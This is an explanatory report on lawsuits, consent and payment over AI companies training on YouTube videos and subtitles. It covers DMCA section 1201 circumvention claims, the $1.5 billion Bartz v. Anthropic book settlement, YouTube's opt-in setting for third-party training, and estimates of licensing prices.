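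David Millette, a YouTuber, brought different claims under state law. In August 2024, nine days after 404 Media published the leaked messages, he sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at his expense) and unfair competition, 404 Media reported. He also sued OpenAI and Google. By July 2026 he had voluntarily dropped the Nvidia and Google cases, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), which still listed his case against OpenAI.

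Claims like Millette's face the same obstacle as X's. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that Stein confirmed in December 2025, in a publisher's suit against OpenAI, that federal copyright law overrides unjust enrichment claims about training.

### Why YouTubers sue over locks

Most YouTubers would find it difficult to bring an ordinary copyright suit because US law requires owners to register a US work before suing for infringement. Registering late also limits the damages and legal fees they can recover. Book authors more often register their work. In May 2026, a judge let three authors continue an infringement suit against Nvidia, which they say trained a model on their books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

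Since November 2025, three channel owners have sued under a different law, section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The plaintiffs are Ted Entertainment, which runs h3h3 Productions, and two makers of golf videos, Matt Fisher and Golfholics. They sued Nvidia first and have since sued Snap, ByteDance, Meta, Apple and Amazon, according to Tubefilter's *Copyright lawsuits against AI companies are starting to pay off*. Section 1201 claims do not require copyright registration, and the plaintiffs acknowledge that most YouTube videos are unregistered.

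Section 1201 also allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of how much the owner lost. Golfholics has 62 videos in the dataset at issue in the Apple case. If a court counted one act per video, damages would total between $12,400 and $155,000.

The claim depends on a distinction between access and copying. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains that the law bans dealing in tools that defeat access controls or copy controls, but bans using such tools only against access controls. According to Kim's *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use* (2026), Nvidia argues that Congress left people free to get past copy controls so that they could make fair use of works. So if YouTube's measures only prevent copying, the YouTubers have no claim.

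### Are public videos locked?

Anyone can watch most YouTube videos without a password, so the companies argue that there is no lock on access. Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) compares a YouTube video to a painting in a glass box. Visitors can see the painting, and the box only limits what else they can do with it. The motion argues that Section 1201's ban on access covers only paintings in a black box. Amazon's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes much the same argument.

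The YouTubers answer, in Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* against Apple, that the public can stream videos but never gets the files. They say each video has a public page address and a separate, hidden address for the file. YouTube scrambles part of the information needed to request the file, using a method called a rolling cipher that changes from time to time. Its player unscrambles this automatically and receives the video in small pieces through temporary links. YouTube also blocks IP addresses that make too many requests, uses tests to catch bots, and checks that requests come from approved software.

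Apple's description fits the technology because viewers never notice the cipher, but the YouTubers' description also fits because the viewer's player has to solve the cipher before the video will play. Blocking heavy users looks less like a lock on a particular video, since everyone else can still watch it.

Most judges have so far let claims about YouTube's measures proceed. In Cordova v. Huneault, a dispute between two creators, a California magistrate judge ruled that YouTube's rolling cipher could be an access control even though the videos were public, as the technology news site Slashdot reported. In April 2026, a New York judge allowed Sony to pursue a similar claim against Udio, an AI music company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

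The YouTubers then won several early rulings. On August 19, 2026, Judge Andre Birotte let their case against Snap go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). Another California judge refused to dismiss the ByteDance suit, finding it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's measures, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Judge Richard Seeborg let the Apple suit proceed on October 9, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported. A New York judge did the same in a similar case against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

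These rulings show that the theory is serious, but not that any company broke the law. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the factual allegations are true. The plaintiffs still have to prove which measures protected their videos and how each company got past them.

Outside YouTube, the results are more mixed. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201* that in July 2026 a California judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, but allowed Google to try again. Eleven days later, a New York judge let Reddit pursue SerpApi for scraping Google's results. Reddit had alleged that SerpApi used proxies and false browser details to evade Google's bot detection, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). In the publisher's suit against OpenAI, Stein held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention. That file tells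 automated visitors which pages to avoid but does not stop them.

Nvidia's *Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim* (2026) gave a hearing date of May 28, 2026. The case was still on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list in July.

### Can a company lose despite fair use?

It may be lawful. ByteDance objected in its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026) that suing only over circumvention would deprive it of a fair use defense. The federal appeals court that covers California treats circumvention as separate from copyright infringement. Other appeals courts have disagreed about whether an owner must show a connection between the two. A company in California could therefore persuade a court that its training was fair use and still owe damages for how it obtained the videos.

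ByteDance also argued that creators had not lost anything through circumvention itself, because a machine that downloads a video does not take away a human viewer, and the company would not otherwise have watched millions of clips with advertisements. That is a sensible objection to counting each download as lost advertising income, but it is less convincing on licensing, because a developer that could not get past the locks would have had more reason to pay for video. ByteDance replied that the plaintiffs had not identified a market for licensing their videos for AI training.

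### Which suits used the reporting?

The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic used Gilbertson and Reisner's July investigation in their complaint, which they filed on August 19, 2024, about five weeks after Proof News published the article. In *Class Action Complaint*, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson (2024) wrote that Anthropic had "admitted" using the Pile. They cited Proof News by name for an Anthropic spokesperson's confirmation that the company had used the dataset for Claude.

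Proof's reporting provided an on-the-record statement about Claude itself, which was valuable to the authors' case but not essential. The authors also cited a Vox article with the same admission and a 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers described taking most of a dataset from the Pile. They cited Reisner's Atlantic articles on Books3 and relied on public reporting to show that their books were in it. The millions of other pirated books that became central to the case came to light later.

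404 Media, which the three channel owners cited, was the more important source for the Nvidia suits. The leaked messages are particularly useful for a section 1201 claim because they describe employees switching IP addresses to avoid blocks. The plaintiffs in the Apple complaint allege similar behavior only "on information and belief," meaning they think it is true but do not yet have direct proof.

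The Apple suit and the July 2024 investigation concern different data. The investigation covered YouTube Subtitles, which contains the subtitle text itself, so a company could train on it without visiting YouTube. The suit is about Panda-70M, a collection of about 70 million video clips that Snap's researchers assembled. The plaintiffs found Apple's use of it in a paper by Apple's researchers. The larger collection from which Snap built Panda-70M lists video IDs and the start and end times of clips, so a developer has to get the footage elsewhere. The plaintiffs therefore accuse Apple itself of getting past YouTube's technical protections. Tubefilter wrongly reported that they did not accuse Apple of scraping directly.

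Finding a video in a known dataset can decide whether a suit survives. Amazon called the case against it "entirely speculative" because the YouTubers had not linked its video model to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. In August 2026, the judge in the ByteDance case dismissed a suit against Adobe because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to show that the company trained on their works.

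The creators whom Gilbertson and Reisner identified can often show that their subtitles were in the Pile, evidence that many plaintiffs lack when they start. But they would have a weak section 1201 claim against a company that only downloaded the Pile, because the company did not have to bypass any of YouTube's technical protections. The August investigation identified far fewer creators, but the conduct it described may well violate section 1201.

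## Were the creators asked, and have any been paid?

No one had asked the creators whom Gilbertson interviewed for permission to use their subtitles. Since her July 2024 article, YouTube has given creators a way to let other companies train on their videos, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. Neither arrangement pays anyone for the subtitles in the Pile.

### What creators told Gilbertson

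"No one came to me and said, 'We would like to use this,'" David Pakman told Proof News. Pakman hosts a politics show that four people work on full time, and the dataset included nearly 160 of its videos. He thought he should get a share if AI companies were making money, and pointed out that some media companies had already signed deals.

Dave Farina, who makes science tutorials and had 140 videos in the dataset, was most worried about competition. He said that if companies were profiting by using his work to build something that would put him out of a job, they needed to discuss compensation or regulation. Julie Walsh Smith, chief executive of Complexly, which makes Crash Course and SciShow, objected to the use of its videos "without our consent." The statement Proof quoted did not mention money.

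Dave Wiskus runs Nebula, a streaming service partly owned by its creators. He called the practice theft and expected studios to use AI to replace as many artists as they could. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports that a Microsoft director warned in an early 2023 memo that millions of people would soon see such use of their work as "an astonishing theft."

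Abigail Thorn, an actor who makes the channel Philosophy Tube, told Marketplace that companies were selling something she had put her heart into. "It makes me feel violated," she said.

Other creators were calmer. The writer of a history show told Gilbertson that this was just capitalism "up to its old tricks." Technology reviewer Marques Brownlee thought Apple technically avoided fault because it had not done the scraping, according to *Hijacking YouTube*, from Passionfruit, which covers the creator business. Gilbertson told Passionfruit that creators also disagreed about whether AI threatened their income. Several doubted that audiences would connect with something a machine had made.

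These interviews show what some creators thought, but not how common each view was. The dataset drew on more than 48,000 channels, and many of the owners Proof contacted did not reply. Passionfruit wrote that many creators, perhaps most, would have agreed if someone had asked, especially for money. That is plausible, but Passionfruit did not cite a survey.

### Three separate demands

In the Marketplace interview, Gilbertson said some creators did not object to companies using their work, but thought they should be told, "given the option" and perhaps paid.

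A company can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. Google has said publicly that it trains on YouTube videos, but gives creators no way to refuse. YouTube lets creators decide whether other companies may train on their videos, but doesn't arrange any payment. Anthropic is paying authors, but never asked for their permission.

Gilbertson has mostly reported the creators' views on consent and pay without offering a policy of her own. She asked whether news organizations whose work was in the dataset should be compensated, and left the question open. She did say that publishers could hardly stay neutral, because AI companies were increasingly likely to take their work even if they signed nothing. She told Passionfruit that until the rules were clearer, she expected large technology companies to "continue to write their own."

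### Asking first, or waiting for an objection

Under an opt-in system, a developer needs the owner's permission before using a work, while an opt-out system lets the developer use it unless the owner objects. The European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive uses opt-out for commercial data mining, and owners must state any objection in their terms of use or in a form that software can read.

Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argued for opt-in consent, because an opt-out system puts the burden on owners and reverses copyright's usual assumption that anyone using a work needs permission. Gilbertson's interviews add a practical reason, because creators who did not know the YouTube Subtitles dataset existed could not have objected to it.

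The most common way to object is through a website's robots.txt file. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied three large training datasets. They found that sites completely blocking at least one major AI organization or web archive accounted for between 20 and 33 percent of the text from the most important domains in April 2024, up from under 3 percent a year earlier.

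Sites blocked some AI companies more than others, partly because a site's robots.txt file can give each crawler separate instructions. In one sample, sites that completely blocked OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the text, while those that blocked Meta held 4.1 percent. Longpre and colleagues also noted that robots.txt is not legally enforceable.

Some site owners may not have written the robots.txt instructions on their own sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website software and search-optimization tools generate at least 10 percent of robots.txt files. YouTubers have even less control, because the file covers a whole site and only YouTube can edit the one on its site. That file would also have offered little protection against EleutherAI's script, which requested subtitles the way a viewer's browser does.

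### YouTube's setting

In December 2024, YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators choose which of 18 other companies may train AI on their videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024). The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* named 17 companies on the list, including Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic. Creators can now give permission to three of the companies that had trained on the Pile without asking them.

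The setting is off by default. A creator can allow particular companies or all of them, and anyone else who holds rights in a video must also agree. YouTube may then give the video to those companies. Developers can use a video's ID to check whether it is available for training, through the same public tool that Proof used to identify the videos in the dataset.

In *Your content & third-party training*, YouTube says creators can change their minds at any time, but that it can't control what another company does. It also says it is not arranging payments "at this time." A creator who chooses "all" also agrees to training by companies that are not on the list, which they may never have heard of.

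YouTube's help page does not give the number of creators who have turned the setting on. The best available evidence comes from Oxylabs, which sells data. TechRadar's *Thousands of YouTubers are letting AI firms train models* reports that Oxylabs assembled 4 million videos from a million channels whose owners had agreed to AI training. That is about 0.02 percent of the more than 20 billion videos on YouTube, but Oxylabs selected videos for its product, so the total with permission is probably higher.

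TechRadar suggested that creators agreed to influence the output of AI models. It quoted Oxylabs' chief executive but no creators, so its explanation is a guess. Some creators may not have minded, like the people Gilbertson described.

### Google's own use

The setting does not apply to Google. In 2024, a Google spokesperson told The New York Times that the company's agreements with creators allowed it to use their videos. Google trains Gemini, its main family of AI models, and Veo 3, which generates video, on YouTube material, and creators cannot opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*. Thubron reported in *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* that Google uses only some of the videos and honors specific agreements with creators.

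This is weak consent, though Google may well be right about its contracts. Many creators did not know about the training, according to Thubron, and those who object can only stop uploading to the site where they earn their living. Amazon now gives people on Twitch, its live-streaming service, more choice. Holt (2026) reported in *Twitch streamers can now refuse to let Amazon train its genAI models* that Twitch had added an opt-out, but thought the training should have been opt-in from the start.

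### Can a creator withdraw?

The Pile still contains subtitles from more than 12,000 deleted YouTube videos, because deleting a video does not remove its subtitles from existing copies of a dataset. By July 2024, EleutherAI's official download site no longer offered the Pile, but it was still available from file-sharing services.

Removing material from a trained model is even harder. Proof wrote, without citing a source, that "once ingested by AI, data cannot be unlearned." Passionfruit made the same claim.

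A developer can remove the material's influence by training a new model without it, although this is expensive for a large model. Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. These methods can make a model less likely to repeat particular passages, but it is much harder to prove that every trace is gone, and suppressed material sometimes comes back after further training.

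For the creators in the dataset, though, Proof's statement is close to the truth. A developer would have to choose to retrain or alter its model, and could not change copies that others already had, such as the many downloads of Salesforce's model.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that consent to training demands too much trust, because creators must rely on developers to keep to the terms indefinitely. It proposes that creators also give or refuse consent to particular uses of their work in a model's output. This would suit someone like Pakman, who found a TikTok video in which a cloned Tucker Carlson voice read one of his scripts word for word. He might allow a model to learn from his show but not to imitate it. However, the developer would have to tell when an output drew on his work, which is difficult when a model has learned from millions of sources.

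### The Anthropic settlement

Authors have had far more success than YouTubers in getting paid. In July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

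According to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments should go out in the week of November 23, 2026, and cover about 70 percent of each award. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) put the first payment at about $2,204 per book, which implies a total of roughly $3,150. Anthropic's IPO made the remaining $450 million due within 30 days.

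A book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror, two pirate collections. It also needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that the book trade and Amazon use. The owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million copies, so the settlement covers roughly 7 percent of them. According to the Authors Guild, the rest included duplicates, foreign editions, and books that lacked an identifying number or timely registration. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* criticized the eligibility rules for excluding many writers whose books Anthropic had pirated.

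Subtitles fail nearly all of these tests because they are not books, they did not come from the two collections, and most YouTube videos are unregistered. Books that Anthropic got only from Books3 did not qualify either.

Anthropic's settlement with authors does not set a price for training, so a YouTuber can't cite its $3,000 per work as the going rate. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so Anthropic's legal exposure came from pirating the books. The settlement also covers only past claims and leaves authors free to sue over what Claude writes.

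### What buyers pay

Pakman noted that news publishers have been able to sell licenses. Brookings cited an estimate by Peter Csathy, an AI expert, that major AI companies had spent about $1 billion on content licenses by January 2025. That was only about 0.1 percent of what they expected to spend on AI.

Pachal blamed legal uncertainty for the slow growth of the market for training data, because nobody wants to set up payments for something a court may soon declare free. Pachal saw more potential in charging AI companies for current information that chatbots use in their answers. That would help newspapers more than it would help a YouTuber with old tutorials.

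Some buyers want private material that they cannot scrape. Handshake, which supplies workers and data to AI companies, offered journalist Jules Roscoe $1,000 for all the documents behind a story, including notes, interview transcripts and drafts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (2026). Each set had to contain at least 50 documents, so the price was at most $20 each. Roscoe saw no ethical reason to accept.

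For video, a hosting service called Sinima quotes $4,000 to $7,500 per hour of eligible footage, or about $67 to $125 per minute. Creators keep 85 percent, according to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026). This is Sinima's own valuation, and it has an interest in attracting creators, so the figures are weaker evidence than records of actual sales.

Suppose a channel has 160 videos, about as many as Pakman had in the dataset, and each lasts 10 minutes. Together they run a little under 27 hours. At Sinima's rates, one license for all of them would cost between about $107,000 and $200,000. The creator would receive $91,000 to $170,000, or roughly $570 to $1,060 per video.

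Few channels should expect that much. The estimate assumes that a buyer wants every video, and it uses a rate for footage, but YouTube Subtitles contains only text. Developers also couldn't pay that rate for everything they now collect. Nvidia's system could take in 80 years of video a day, which would cost at least $2.8 billion a day at Sinima's lowest rate. If companies had to pay for all their video, they would probably use much less of it or pay far lower prices.

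### Is one video worth anything?

AI companies can argue that a single work adds almost nothing to a model, so a fair price would be close to zero and would not cover the cost of negotiating it. The figures for OpenELM, the Apple model trained partly on the Pile, support this argument. The subtitles made up roughly one billion of the model's 1.8 trillion training tokens. If Apple had set aside $1 billion for training data and divided it equally among the tokens, the payment would have been about $3 per video.

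A channel with 160 videos would have received about $500, and the average channel in the dataset about $12. A first email to most of these creators would have cost Apple more than $12, and a contract would have cost more still. Brian Morrissey, a media writer whom Pachal cites, argues that a model needs only one good version of easily replaced content, such as an enchilada recipe, so the owner of the second-best has nothing to sell.

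Counting tokens is a crude way to measure value, since a clear chemistry lesson may improve a model more than the same amount of chatter. A better measure might make Farina's share several times larger, but he would still be negotiating over a small sum.

The argument is much weaker for creators as a group, because a developer can do without any one video but not without all of them. Jai Vipra, an AI policy researcher, told Proof that transcribed speech was potentially a "gold mine" because it helps models learn how people talk. If each creator negotiates alone, the developer can reject each one as unnecessary and still end up with the whole collection.

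A collective license deals with this by having one organization negotiate for many owners and divide the money. Musicians have long used such organizations to collect fees from radio stations and concert venues, where separate contracts for every song would be unworkable. An example in AI is Getty Images, which trained an image generator only on pictures from its licensed library and pays royalties to contributors, according to *Dream machine* (2026).

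The cost of negotiating should be a particularly small problem on YouTube. It already has lists of willing creators and interested developers, and it already pays many creators a share of advertising revenue. It could probably add a license fee without contacting each creator separately.

Developers would still need a reason to pay for a collective license. Anthropic settled with hundreds of thousands of rights holders at once because it faced a trial over piracy. If courts decide that developers may train on YouTube videos for free, an organization of creators could offer convenience and better files, but it would struggle to charge much.

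Payment also might not protect creators from competition. Farina and Wiskus feared that models would replace the people who supplied the training data, and Gilbertson told Marketplace that this added "insult to injury." According to Pachal, a document in the New York Times lawsuit showed that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT had called its products "largely substitutive, period." The lawsuit concerns news, so the remark does not show that viewers will give up their favorite YouTubers, but it makes the fear more plausible.

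*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) uses an economic model to show how payment could lead AI to displace more creators. Without payment, a creator in the model who cannot earn enough from her audience leaves the platform and takes her training data with her. If the platform shares some of its AI revenue equally among creators who contribute data, she may stay and supply data that improves the AI even after it has taken over her audience.

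This result is theoretical, and much depends on how large the payments are, but it suggests that creators who want to keep making videos for people should care about the right to refuse as well as the fee. A $500 payment would do little to make up for Farina losing his three million subscribers to a model trained on his videos.
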